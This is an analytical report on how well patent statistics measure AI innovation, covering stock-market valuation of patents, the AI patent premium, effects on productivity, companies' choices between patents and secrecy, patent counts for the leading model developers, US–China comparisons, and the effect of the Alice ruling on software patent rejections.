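The larger firm's patents have an estimated value a thousand times higher because the firm's market value is a thousand times higher. Part of the difference is real, since a firm with a billion customers can earn more from a given improvement than one with a million. But equally good inventions at the two firms get very different estimates, and when enthusiasm about AI doubles a company's share price, the estimated value of its next patents doubles too.

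The 0.01% return keeps the arithmetic simple but is unrealistically low. In the data of Kogan and colleagues, the median attributed return is 0.27%, and 99% of patents have more than 0.11%. At the median, each of the larger firm's ten patents would be worth about $614 million. Under the formula, a firm that receives patents every week with the median return would gain patents worth 32% of its market value each year (0.27% × 2.27 × 52). The dollar figures for frequent patentees are therefore hard to take literally. Kogan and colleagues concede that their averages seem a bit high compared with a survey of 7,752 European patents, in which inventors put the minimum selling price of about 68% below €1 million.

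They also regress the logarithm of a patent's value on its citations and the factors in the table, which shows how much of the variation in estimated values comes from the firm.

| What the regression includes, besides citations | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Technology class and year | 20.5% |
| The same, plus firm size | 70.7% |
| The same, plus firm size and volatility | 79.0% |
| The same, plus firm size, volatility and which firm it is | 92.5% |
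| Technology class and year, plus which firm it is in which year | 95.2% |

Less than 5% of the variation in patent value is between patents in the same technology that one firm receives in the same year. The gain in value from one extra citation falls from 3.2% to 0.1% as the regressions control more fully for the firm.

The estimates still contain some information. When Kogan and colleagues replaced the grant dates with random dates from the same year, 500 times over, the link between value and citations within firms disappeared. Adding up a firm's estimates also has an advantage over counting its patents, because splitting one invention into ten patents granted on the same day does not raise the total. But the share price does not show how much each of the ten patents is worth. Consistent with this, *Information Bundling and Capital Market Feedback* finds that managers learn more from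 the market's response when their firm receives fewer patents on the same day.

The method also assumes that investors learn nothing about the invention itself on the day of grant, so the share price moves only because the legal right is now certain. *Patent Information Disclosure and Market Reactions* (Dang, Motohashi and Zhao, 2025) studied drug patents with a matching scientific paper and found that share prices react considerably when the paper appears. AI researchers often publish early too, so investors may have had years to price in an AI invention by the day of grant.

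### Are AI patents worth more?

Fang and colleagues take the values for US patents from Kogan and colleagues and apply the same method to listed Chinese companies. In both countries, and in all seven areas of AI they examine, the average AI patent is worth more than the average non-AI patent. In the United States, the gap is widest in machine learning, planning and language processing, and narrower in vision and speech. American patents are worth more overall, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the size of the American market and its companies.

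They argue that the Chinese result is hard to reconcile with the view that companies there patent purely to collect subsidies. But the formula gives every patent a positive value whatever the share price does, so Chinese AI patents would have positive values even if investors ignored them. Only the gap in value between AI and other patents could be informative, and differences in firm size can create such a gap. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example each receive 100 patents, and each firm's AI patents are worth as much as its others.

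| | Firm worth $1 trillion | Firm worth $1 billion | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 40 at $22.7 million | 10 at $22,700 | $18.2 million |
| Other patents | 60 at $22.7 million | 90 at $22,700 | $9.1 million |

Comparing plain averages makes AI patents appear to be worth twice as much, though neither firm's AI patents are worth more than its other patents. Fang and colleagues compare averages in this way. Firm size probably explains part of the gap they find, because their list of leading holders of US patents has IBM, Microsoft and Google as the top three in machine learning, planning and language processing. In vision, where the gap is smaller, Canon, Toshiba, Ricoh and Xerox are among the top ten.

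Size can inflate the AI premium between firms, but a second error hides part of any premium within them. Arora and colleagues point out that the method assumes all of a firm's patents in a given year come from the same distribution of values. Using the estimates to compare two groups of patents is therefore inconsistent, and if the groups do differ, the method pulls their averages together. Patents that a firm receives on the same day also get identical values, so if Microsoft receives 20 AI patents and 30 others on one Tuesday, the formula cannot show an AI premium.

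Arora and colleagues suggest comparing the unfiltered share returns on days when a firm receives one type of patent with those on days when it receives the other. They also offer an extended version of the formula, which allows the two types to have different distributions. They advise against comparing the original estimates across firms or industries. They tested all three approaches on 1.4 million US patents, comparing other groups, such as patents by large and small teams. The unfiltered returns gave the largest differences and the original method the smallest. Both alternatives need enough days on which a firm receives only one type of patent, and the largest AI companies probably have few such days.

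Narrower comparisons also find a premium for AI patents. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) excludes software companies, compares AI patents with other patents from the same industry and technology class, and finds a premium of about 6%. Two of the errors above would make this estimate too low, since the study uses stock-market estimates and identifies AI patents with the USPTO's dataset, which mislabels many. *Economic Value of AI Innovation* (Mahmud, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) finds, in preliminary results from matched samples, that AI patents have higher values than other IT patents.

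David, de Souza and Schommer (2026), in *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom*, estimate that a firm's value rises by $71 million on average after an AI patent, more than after any other type of patent. Because the average is in dollars, large firms weigh heavily in it. A gain of $71 million is 0.007% of the value of a $1 trillion company and 7% of the value of a $1 billion company.

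Together, these studies make a modest premium for listed firms plausible, but they do not support using the raw gap to measure how much better AI inventions are.

### Owners without a share price

Share prices give no value for the patents of universities, private companies or most start-ups. This gap is large in China, where seven of the ten biggest AI patent holders listed by Fang and colleagues are Huawei, the utility State Grid and five universities, none of which has shares on a stock exchange. Their paper's conclusion nevertheless extends the market-value premium to "non-market actors in China". Such a premium could be measured for state-owned companies with listed shares, but not for universities.

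For these owners, Fang and colleagues use citations instead. They calculate how often Chinese private firms cite AI patents from each type of owner, adjust for how many patents each type holds, and rescale the scores to add up to 1. Private firms score 0.467, state-owned firms 0.321, and universities and research institutes 0.212. Because the last two total 0.533, they conclude that private firms are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on those of other private firms.

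Adding the two state-sector scores together is misleading. If private firms had no preference, each of the three types would score 0.333, and the two state-sector types would total 0.667. The actual total is 0.533, so private firms cite state-sector patents less than they would if they had no preference. Per patent, they cite other private firms about 1.5 times as much as they cite state-owned firms and 2.2 times as much as they cite universities. The scores show that private firms use state-sector inventions, which is evidence against calling those inventions worthless, but they don't support a premium.

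### Patents and the productivity of firms

Even an accurate estimate of a patent's private value does not show that the patent made its owner more productive. The simplest measure of productivity is value added per employee, where value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Total factor productivity also accounts for the firm's machines and buildings.

Kogan and colleagues followed listed American firms from 1950 to 2010. They measured each firm's innovation as the total estimated value of its patents divided by its assets, then compared the firm's growth over the next five years with its own innovation and that of other firms in its industry. The table shows the growth that followed a one-standard-deviation increase in each of these two measures.

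| Change after five years | Firm's own innovation | Rivals' innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | +4.6% | −3.8% |
| Output | +3.2% | −5.1% |
| Employees | +2.5% | −2.7% |
| Total factor productivity | +2.4% | −1.7% |

When innovation was measured by citation-weighted patents instead, the firm's own gains were similar but somewhat weaker, and the losses from rivals' innovation disappeared. This suggests that share prices reflect how much business a patent takes from competitors, while citations do not.

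The first studies of AI patents also found large differences. In a 2020 study, Dean Alderucci and colleagues matched US patents to Census records and found that firms with AI patents had 25% faster employment growth and 40% faster revenue growth than comparable firms. In 2021, Giacomo Damioli, Vincent Van Roy and Daniel Vertesy studied 5,257 firms worldwide that had filed AI patents between 2000 and 2016. AI patents were associated with higher output per worker, even after accounting for the firms' other patents. This association appeared mainly in smaller firms and in services. Both studies cover the period before generative AI, so they are weak evidence about the effects of current systems.

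Chen and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the value of a firm's AI patents was associated with a market share 0.5 percentage points higher the next year (the average share was 6.5%). Profit margins were 0.3 points higher. David and colleagues found that firms with AI patents grow significantly faster than firms with other patents.

*Harnessing Strategic Technologies for Europe's Competitiveness* (Bottoni, Gentile and colleagues, 2026), published by the European Commission, covers a broader group of technologies. It compares 20,272 firms with patents in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Firms with at least one patent in a technology the EU calls strategic had 13.2% more value added per employee than firms with only other patents. The calculation adjusts for country, industry, age and number of employees. The difference was 11.1% for the "deep tech" subgroup and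 17.4% for net-zero technologies.

These figures are for deep tech, which includes AI-enabled systems and computer vision but also batteries, exoskeletons and gene drives, so they are not an estimate for AI alone. The team used ChatGPT-4 to match technologies to classification codes and checked about 100 of the codes by hand.

The study also counts a firm as strategic if it has even one such patent, so firms with many patents of any kind are more likely to qualify. The strategic list covers about 12% of all codes. If each patent had a 12% chance of falling on the list, a firm with one patent would have a 12% chance of qualifying, and a firm with 20 patents would have a 92% chance. The regression adjusts for the number of employees but not the number of patents, so part of the 13.2% may arise because firms with many patents are more productive.

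### Cause, effect and selection

Productive firms can afford more research, lawyers and patents, so productivity may lead to patents rather than the other way round. Bottoni and colleagues average productivity over 2014 to 2023 but use patents from 2004 to the start of 2024. A firm that filed its first strategic patent in 2023 therefore counts as strategic for the whole decade, though the patent cannot have raised its productivity in 2015.

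A footnote in the same paper reports a better test, which compares changes in productivity between firms that obtained strategic patents from 2019 onwards and firms that had none from 2014 onwards. This removes any existing productivity gap, provided the two groups' productivity would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimated effect was about 2.6%, a fifth of the headline 13.2%, and narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058). The team calls the analysis preliminary, but it suggests that most of the 13.2% reflects existing differences between the firms rather than an effect of the patents.

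Chen and colleagues find that firms with a low market share are more likely to begin patenting AI. If such firms tend to recover anyway, this selection will make their later gains look like a return on AI. A related problem arises in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), which measures a technical field's readiness for AI by the share of AI patents in it. Firms that are good at AI file some of those patents and so raise their own field's score. As a check, the study repeats its estimate without the firms that applied for AI patents.

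To help separate cause from effect, Chen and colleagues use the 2012 success of AlexNet, a neural network whose performance at image recognition surprised most researchers. Afterwards, the value of AI patents rose by 32% among non-IT firms with a high potential to use AI. These firms did not cause AlexNet's success, so reverse causation is unlikely. But because estimated patent values rise with share prices, anything else that made investors value these firms more highly after 2012 would also raise the estimates. The result is better evidence that investors responded to the technology than that the patents made firms more productive.

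### Why the values do not add up to GDP

A patent's value is the sum of the profits that investors expect from it over many years, discounted to today, whereas gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in one year. Multiplying a country's AI patents by their average value therefore does not give their contribution to GDP, even if every value is exact.

A patent's private value also differs from its social value. Suppose a patent on a cheaper way of running neural networks lets its owner charge customers $1 million more for the same service. The owner's value added per employee rises, even though nobody has produced more. If the owner instead takes $1 million of sales from a rival, it gains at the rival's expense. The losses that Kogan and colleagues find among competitors suggest that such transfers are large.

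Spillovers, the benefits an invention brings to people who do not pay its owner for them, can make a patent's private value understate its benefit to society. If a rival reads the patent and finds a still cheaper method, the rival's customers gain and the original owner may lose. Chen and colleagues therefore treat private value as a lower bound on the benefit to society, but this holds only if the spillovers are larger than the profits the owner takes from rivals.

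Measuring spillovers and lost business separately requires data on a firm's neighbours and competitors. To capture both, *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026) calculates the average number of AI patents and trademarks per firm in the same province and in the same industry, excluding the firm itself.

Economy-wide data avoid the problem of transfers between firms, since one firm's gain and another's loss cancel out. Kogan and colleagues built an index of the total value of patents in the United States. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with output between 1.6% and 6.5% higher over five years and total factor productivity between 0.6% and 3.5% higher, depending on the specification. This is good evidence that valuable patents are associated with growth, but the data end in 2010.

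Studies of AI have not found the same. In 2023, Aleksandra Parteka and Aleksandra Kordalska added AI patents and publications to a model of productivity growth across countries and found that they played a negligible role. In March 2026, David and colleagues also reported no effect of AI on the American economy as a whole, although the firms that patent it have grown strongly. They think this is because too few firms have adopted the technology. The same pattern could arise if the patenting firms' gains were other firms' losses.

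The national accounts include software and AI, but they measure spending rather than patents. Under the System of National Accounts, the international rules for calculating GDP, spending on software and research already counts as investment. The 2025 edition classes AI as a type of software and adds data as a separate asset. When a company develops software for its own use, statisticians generally value it at what it cost to make.

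If the Korean company spends $10 million developing its method for shrinking neural networks, the national accounts record $10 million of investment. If the stock market values the patent at $50 million, that value is not added to GDP, because any extra phones the company sells will be counted in the year it makes them, and adding the $50 million would count the same gains twice. An AI company without patents adds to GDP in the same way, through its spending and sales.

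The accounts can also record a patent's income in a different country from the one where the invention was made. If the company transfers the patent to its Irish subsidiary, the licence fees count towards Irish GDP, although the engineers work in Toronto and Seoul. In 2015 Irish GDP grew by about a quarter, largely because multinational companies had moved intellectual property and other assets to Ireland.

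## Testing whether patents track software and AI innovation

Every measure so far starts from a patent. If a company keeps a training method secret, that method has no citations, no renewal fees and no grant date on which a share price could move, so better weights cannot put it back into the figures. The size of the gap depends on the propensity to patent, the share of inventions for which their owners seek a patent. Write P for a country's patents, I for its inventions and p for its propensity to patent:

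P = p × I

Dividing one country's figures by another's gives:

P₁ / P₂ = (p₁ / p₂) × (I₁ / I₂)

*Owning the Intelligence* reports that Chinese applicants received 2.7 times as many AI patents as American applicants from 2010 to 2023. If, hypothetically, Chinese firms sought patents on 60% of their AI inventions and American firms on 22%, the two countries would have made about the same number of inventions. Actual percentages are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from surveys of American companies.

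### How companies protect inventions

In 1994 Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed managers of research laboratories in American manufacturing. In most industries the managers rated secrecy and being first to market above patents. According to Clancy, the average respondent sought patents on 49% of new products and less than a third of new processes. The share for products was below 33% in eight of the 34 industries and about 66% in four others, so one industry could have twice as many patents as another with the same number of new products.

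A way of training a neural network is a process, and the chatbot that customers use is a product. The survey left out software companies, but if AI companies behave like the manufacturers that took part, patents will cover their products better than the methods they use to build them.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government's agency for research statistics, does include them. NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry* gives 2021 results from the Annual Business Survey, which covers companies of every size. NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* covers only companies with at least ten employees that spent $50,000 or more on R&D in 2022. The table combines the two sources. A utility patent is the ordinary American patent, which covers an invention rather than a design.

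| Share of companies | Software publishers | Pharmaceuticals | All manufacturing | All industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All companies, 2021** | | | | |
| Have utility patents | 17.0% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| Have trade secrets | 40.1% | 45.1% | 20.7% | 7.3% |
| **Companies with R&D, 2022** | | | | |
| Rate utility patents very important | 16.2% | 59.2% | 32.0% | 28.1% |
| Rate trade secrets very important | 45.0% | 64.7% | 47.6% | 45.5% |
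| Rate copyrights very important | 43.8% | 21.6% | 23.4% | 26.1% |

Software publishers are about twice as likely as manufacturers to have a patent, because manufacturing includes bakeries and print shops, few of which do any research. Among companies that do research, software publishers are half as likely as manufacturers to call patents very important.

Software publishers and manufacturers rate trade secrets as almost equally important, but software publishers value patents less and copyright more. A drug company that values secrecy usually values patents as well, because it must disclose a great deal about a drug to regulators and a rival can analyse the pill.

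The pharmaceutical figure is uncertain. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026), part of *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*, cites 34% instead of 59.2%, using a different set of survey tables. That is still about twice the software figure. There is also little sign that companies in general are moving from patents to secrecy. In the 2018 round of the survey, NCSES found that 31.3% of R&D companies in all industries rated patents very important and 51.7% rated trade secrets very important. By 2022, both shares had fallen by about the same proportion.

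These percentages count companies, not inventions, so they don't measure the propensity to patent. Clancy notes that companies with at least one patent perform more than 90% of American R&D. That figure would include the R&D of a company with one patent and 500 secret inventions, so it doesn't show that patents cover most inventions. Studies that start from a list of inventions generally find much lower shares. Studies of prize competitions usually match only 10% to 30% of the inventions to a patent, although a Japanese study matched nearly all of them. These shares are probably lower bounds, because researchers can miss a patent that protects an invention but describes it in different words. Clancy concludes that firms patent fewer than half of all inventions.

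### Small firms and industry labels

Large companies are more likely to consider patents very important. In 2022, 58.3% of R&D companies with at least 25,000 employees did so, compared with 27.3% of those with 10 to 19 employees. VoxEU's *Innovation and appropriability*, a summary of research by Filippo Mezzanotti and Timothy Simcoe, also finds that firm size explains a significant share of the differences in how firms use intellectual property. But according to Clancy's account of the same research, size and industry together explain only about 14% of the variation in patents per dollar of R&D, so firms of similar size in the same industry still patent at different rates.

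A software boom among small companies could leave few traces in patent data. NCSES's *Annual Business Survey* (2026) shows that R&D costs at software publishers with fewer than ten employees rose from $397 million in 2019 to $949 million in 2023, while those at equally small pharmaceutical companies fell from $260 million to $66 million. An analyst who relied on patents would probably give too much weight to the pharmaceutical companies.

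Counting patents by industry can understate software patenting because much of the software business falls outside the "software publishers" category. NCSES's *U.S. patent applications and patents issued to companies* records 4,278 applications from software publishers in 2022 and 13,486 from pharmaceutical companies. Adding data processing and hosting, other information services and computer systems design raises the software figure to 24,767, which is 15% of all applications by companies with R&D and nearly twice the pharmaceutical total.

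A report by the US patent office classes software publishing as patent-intensive, but this doesn't contradict the surveys. According to Nemecek, writing for SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes regional innovation, the report classes an industry as intensive in a type of intellectual property if it obtains more per employee than the economy-wide average. Software publishing is one of only three industries, out of 210, that are intensive in all four types: utility patents, design patents, trademarks and copyright. But the average includes shops, restaurants and hospitals, where hardly any company has a patent, so software publishers can easily exceed that average and still patent a small share of what they invent.

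### Secrecy, papers and open models

Companies that build AI models have several alternatives to patents and often combine them. Building a large language model involves many decisions about which text to collect, how to clean it, how to design the network and how to run the training. Training produces a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds.

The simplest alternative to patenting is secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, design, training data and training method out of its technical report, giving competition as one reason. Secrecy involves no fees and has no 20-year limit, but it doesn't protect a company from a rival that finds the same method independently. The law can also impose secrecy, though on far fewer inventions than companies choose to hide. At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, about 6,500 US patents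 were under orders restricting the release of information about them, mostly for national security, according to the National Science Board.

A company can also publish a paper, which attracts researchers and establishes who had the idea first. It can still patent the idea, but in Europe it generally has to file before publishing, while American law allows it to file up to a year afterwards. Google filed for a patent on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, shortly before its researchers published the idea in 2017. A plain count gives that patent the same weight as IBM's patent on queuing for an aircraft toilet.

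Anyone may use and change open-source code under the terms of its copyright licence. The code also counts as earlier technology when an examiner judges whether a later patent application is new, so a company can release code partly to stop others patenting the idea. Some licences, such as Apache 2.0, include permission to use the contributors' patents, so a company that gives its code away may also hold patents on it.

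A company that releases an open-weight model lets others download and run it, but need not reveal the training data or the full method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. Other companies could build on R1 immediately without having to cite a patent.

An invention kept secret appears in no public record. A published method is missing from patent counts if nobody applied for a patent first, but it appears in counts of scientific papers. Analysts can trace an open model through its downloads and the products built on it. If they know which route companies prefer, they can choose where to look for inventions missing from patent counts, unless the companies kept them secret.

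### Patents held by the leading model developers

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, of which only Google is a large patent holder. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports figures from IFI Claims, a patent data company, on US applications in 2025. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* gives worldwide totals for generative AI.

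| Company | US applications in 2025 (Axios) | Generative AI patent families, 2014–25 (WIPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | 671 | 1,083 |
| Microsoft | 585 | 865 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 filings |
| Anthropic | 7 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0 | – |
| xAI | 0 | – |
| SoftBank | – | 2,985 |
| IBM | – | 821 |
| Nvidia | – | 497 |

Samsung applied for 20 times as many patents as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. SoftBank holds the most generative AI patents in the world, but it is better known for investing in AI companies than for its own models. IBM has the largest portfolio in *Owning the Intelligence*, with 9,138 AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023, but its language models are not among the strongest. Its patents cover 14 years and many kinds of AI, so they may well describe real inventions, but they are a very poor guide to which company can build the best model.

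Because patent applications are published after a delay, a 2025 count that IFI Claims could complete by July 2026 probably consists of applications published in 2025, most of them filed in 2023 and 2024. Newer filings by OpenAI and Anthropic may still be unpublished. DeepSeek and xAI, which have counts of zero, may also have unpublished applications or applications in other countries. *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone*, from Digital Science, which owns IFI Claims, reports that Alibaba, one of China's main model developers, filed only four US applications, but Chinese companies file mostly at home.

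Totals for a single company vary widely as well:

| Source | What it counts for OpenAI | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | US applications in 2025 | 27 |
| WIPO | Filings worldwide, late 2025 | 35 |
| PatentVest | Patent families owned | 69 |
| GreyB | Patent documents worldwide | 140 |

PatentVest, an advisory firm, attributes 49 of the 69 families to OpenAI's own filings. The other 20 came through Rain and Rockset, so a count by current owner credits OpenAI with inventions made elsewhere. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* counts each document separately, and only 46 of its 140 are grants. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* counts 61 Anthropic patents by September 2025, which is hard to reconcile with seven US applications in a year unless Anthropic bought patents or the total includes several documents per invention. All three firms sell patent services, so their totals deserve some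 caution. Even by the highest count, OpenAI is far behind Google.

What the patents cover matters more than how many there are. WIPO finds that OpenAI's filings concern features such as image generation, text editing and ways of combining text with other media, rather than the basic design of its models. PatentVest also finds no patents on model design, the main training stage or methods of making models behave as intended. This makes commercial sense because OpenAI can see a rival's text editor but not how the rival trained its model. Patents therefore leave out most of what keeps companies like OpenAI at the frontier, and weighting patents by citations cannot correct for important inventions that were never patented.

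### Do patents predict innovation measured in other ways?

Patents may still be useful for measuring innovation across larger groups of firms, even though they fail to pick out the leading model developers. Clancy reviewed studies that compare patents with independent measures of innovation. In these studies, firms with more patents were more likely to launch products with new barcodes, and semiconductor firms with more patents were more likely to offer products with better storage capacity. Across 28 technologies, those with more patents improved faster on measures such as the light produced per dollar.

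These links are real but weak. A firm with 10% more patents typically scores much less than 10% higher on the other measure. The link with productivity growth often appears only when economists separate valuable patents from the rest. Aakash Kalyani, for example, counts only "creative" patents, those with unusually many new technical phrases. Creative patents per person track productivity growth better than total patents per person do.

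Clancy then asked whether research based on patents reaches different conclusions from research based on other data. He looked at 37 of his own articles that discussed both kinds of evidence on the same question, such as what makes firms more inventive. He judged that the two basically agreed in about 85% of them (roughly 31) and that the evidence was mixed in the rest. This figure is only an informed estimate, because he chose the questions and judged the agreement himself. It also concerns innovation in general, not AI.

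The more important limit is that the studies in his sample seldom rank anyone by raw counts. Suppose firm X normally files 10 patents a year and firm Y files 100. In a year when filings rise by 20% overall, X files 18 and Y files 120. A careful study compares each firm with its own average and the general trend. Y filed what the trend implies, while X filed six more than the expected 12, so X had the unusually inventive year.

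This adjustment works because it removes whatever makes Y file more every year, including its legal department and its filing habits. But it also removes any lasting difference in inventiveness between X and Y, which is what a country ranking is meant to show. Clancy's 85% therefore supports using patents to study what changes innovation, but gives little support to the claim that China or the United States is ahead. Clancy also warns against comparing firms, cities or years by raw counts.

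### Tests at one date and over time

The usual way to test patent counts is to correlate them with another measure of innovation across countries or firms in a single year. The main risk is that differences in size produce the correlation. A country with ten times the population of another will probably have more patents, scientific papers and programmers, so all three will correlate. Dividing each measure by population or R&D spending shows whether countries that patent a lot for their size also rank high on the other measure for their size.

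Correlating two totals over time is almost useless as a test, because any two series that grow every year will correlate, even AI patents and sales of electric cars. Comparing year-to-year growth rates, with an allowance for the publication delay, is a better test. Patents can correlate well with another measure at one date and much less well over time, as they did with R&D in Griliches's comparison.

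WIPO's data on types of generative AI allow a rough test of whether patents track innovation. Older image generators used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which train two networks against each other. Large language models took off commercially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023, offices still published more patent families on GANs (2,370) than on large language models (881). By 2025, the figures were 5,245 for GANs and more than 14,100 for large language models. The shift did appear in the patent data, but about two years after it was in the news.

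Patents tracked the decline of GANs much less well. WIPO considers GANs no longer at the forefront, and diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, have replaced them in widely used image generators. Yet diffusion models had just under 4,000 new patent families in 2025, fewer than GANs, whose count had more than doubled in two years. Publication delay explains only part of this, because diffusion models were already popular in 2022. Companies keep patenting improvements to a technology after the leading researchers have moved on.

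Grants add a further delay. Axios reports that new AI grants in the United States have begun to level off, while American applications for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) rose by 40% in 2025. An analyst who looked only at grants could conclude that American AI was slowing down.

Hiring data offer a way to check patent counts at the firm level. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson used résumés and job advertisements to estimate how many AI workers American firms employed. They identified AI skills by how often each appeared in advertisements alongside core terms such as machine learning. Firms that invested more in AI workers grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly through new products. Comparing these estimates with patent records could show which kinds of firm have many AI workers but no AI patents. But hiring measures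 effort rather than results, and a firm may employ AI specialists only to install other companies' tools.

Spending on R&D and software has a similar weakness because it also measures effort, but companies record it whether or not they patent. If software investment in an industry doubles and patents stay flat, then probably companies are patenting a smaller share of their inventions, the spending has become less inventive, or the patents have not followed yet. Survey answers on secrecy can help distinguish between these explanations.

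### The United States and China

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI by both patents and other measures, but which of them ranks first depends on the measure. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The American lead over China in models, 2.7 to one, is almost exactly as large as the Chinese lead in patents. The two measures differ even more for South Korea, whose applicants received nearly half as many AI patents as American applicants from 2010 to 2023, but which had one notable model in 2024.

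China also leads on some measures other than patents. According to the same index, it published more AI papers than any other country in 2023, 23.2% of the total, and those papers received the most citations. The United States led in the 100 most cited papers, as it does in citations per patent. China therefore leads in counts of both patents and papers, while the United States leads in measures of the very best work, whether they come from patents, papers or models.

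This suggests that whether one measures the volume of AI development or only the most advanced work matters more than whether one uses patents or other data. A count of all AI patents plausibly measures how much AI development takes place in a country, though anything that encourages its companies to file inflates the count. It has little to do with how many frontier models the country produces, which depends on a few companies with huge computing budgets.

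The United States has an even larger lead in private AI investment, which the index put at $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. But these figures cover only investors' money going into AI companies, so they leave out state funding and internal spending by firms like Tencent. Both are large in China, so the gap in total AI spending is surely smaller than twelve to one.

### The case for using patents anyway

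Defenders of patent statistics accept most of these criticisms but argue that the alternatives are worse for comparing many countries over long periods. The National Science Board warns that patents are neither representative of all inventions nor a consistent measure of innovation. It cites a study that found evidence of commercial use for only 21.5% of patents linked to American defence and small-business research programmes. It still publishes patent figures, because they offer "unique and useful insights into the inventions deemed valuable enough to patent".

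Each patent has a date, a technical field and the names and addresses of its inventors and owners, and anyone can check a suspicious total by looking up the patents behind it. The records go back many decades in most industrial countries, and applicants at one office all follow the same rules. No alternative data source has all these advantages. The list of notable AI models contains a few dozen entries a year, chosen partly by judgement, and it cannot be used to measure innovation in the car industry or a region of Italy. Hiring data come from commercial databases whose coverage varies from country to country.

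Official surveys are the best way to find inventions without patents, but they are poor sources of long time series. For the Annual Business Survey on 2022, NCSES (2024) removed one module that covered intellectual property and added a different one. The survey went to about 850,000 businesses and 62% responded, although the law required them to. None of the first tables for 2023, which NCSES released in August 2026, covered intellectual property. Few governments run comparable surveys, and managers in China and the United States may mean different things when they rate something "very important".

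Patents are therefore good enough for several questions about AI. They can show which industries are adding AI to their products, particularly in manufacturing, where firms patent heavily. They can also show where the engineers work, which fields a country's companies concentrate on, and who may be able to demand licence fees from whom. Studies of firms can use patents to measure the effect of a tax credit or research grant, as long as they compare each firm with itself over time and the policy does not itself pay for patents.

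Patent data is not good enough to determine which country or company has the most capable AI. Comparing the models themselves is a better starting point, and patents can then help show who else is building on them. Patents alone can't show whether AI innovation has sped up or slowed down, because filings also rise when a government pays for them or a court widens the range of software that companies can patent.

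## When laws and incentives change the count

A court ruling or a subsidy can change the propensity to patent (p in the equation P = p × I) within months, while the number of inventions (I) changes slowly. Software patent counts are especially sensitive to such changes because patent offices disagree about which programs qualify for a patent and have changed their rules several times. China, where nearly half of all applications originate, also paid its companies to file for about two decades.

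### American software patents from State Street to Alice

Courts have long read Section 101 of US patent law to exclude abstract ideas, including mathematics. In the 1990s the United States made software much easier to patent. The patent office's 1996 guidelines on computer-related inventions gave examiners a flowchart and created explicit "safe harbors" for eligible claims, as Costello notes in an appendix to a Yale Law Journal article.

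In 1998 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled in *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* that a system for pooling mutual funds' assets could be patented because its calculations produced a "useful, concrete and tangible result". Applications in the US patent office's main class for business methods rose from about 1,300 in the 1998 fiscal year to about 7,800 in 2000. The internet boom came at the same time, so the ruling explains only part of the rise. Bessen and Hunt found that research spending, the number of programmers and productivity could not fully account for the growth in software patents in the 1990s. They attributed the remainder to patents becoming more cost-effective.

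The Supreme Court then narrowed what could be patented. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), a case about a medical test, it asked whether a claim amounts to an abstract idea or a law of nature and, if so, whether it adds an inventive step beyond the routine. It applied the same two questions to software in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (June 2014). Alice's patents covered using a computer as a go-between in financial trades to make sure both sides could pay. The Court held that running a familiar business practice on an ordinary computer was not enough to qualify for a patent.

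### Measuring the effect of Alice

If software grants fall after 2014, programmers may be inventing less or examiners may be refusing more. Toole and Pairolero (2020), in *Adjusting to Alice*, separated these explanations by studying only applications filed before the Alice decision. Because the inventions and claims predated the decision, a sudden change in how examiners treated them could not come from a change in invention.

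They recorded whether the first office action, the examiner's first written response, included an eligibility rejection under Section 101. They then compared 33 patent classes that had featured in court cases about abstract ideas with 382 classes that had not featured in any eligibility case. The 33 classes held a third of the applications.

| First responses with an eligibility rejection | Before Alice | After Alice | Change |
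|---|---|---|---|
| Affected classes | 21.11% | 28.34% | +7.23 points |
| Other classes | 5.42% | 6.18% | +0.76 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +6.47 points |

Subtracting the change in the other classes, a method called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any office-wide change, such as stricter supervision of examiners. Toole and Pairolero's regression also adjusts for the examiner, the technology, the month, and the number and length of the claims. The estimated effect is 4.66 percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rejection rate. Applications written in more abstract language fared worse, with an extra 1.7 points for each standard deviation of abstractness.

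The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ruling. The gap between them was steady from January 2013 to May 2014, apart from small deviations in two months, and jumped in July 2014. However, Colleen Chien's study of office actions, as summarised by the law blog Written Description, found that software rejections were falling between Mayo and Alice. If they were falling faster than rejections elsewhere, the true effect of Alice was larger than the estimate.

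About 47 more of every 1,000 applications in the affected classes received an eligibility rejection. The number of patents lost could be smaller than that, because applicants can amend their claims and try again, or larger, because the rejections that examiners would have made anyway probably became harder to overcome. The estimate shows that the series breaks in 2014, but it cannot be used to correct the number of grants.

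Alice also made the outcome depend more on which examiner an applicant got. The variance in rejection rates between examiners rose by about 30% from its average level before Alice. Toole and Pairolero report a rise of roughly 61% because they divided the increase by the standard deviation of that variance across technologies.

### Guidance moved examiners more than rulings did

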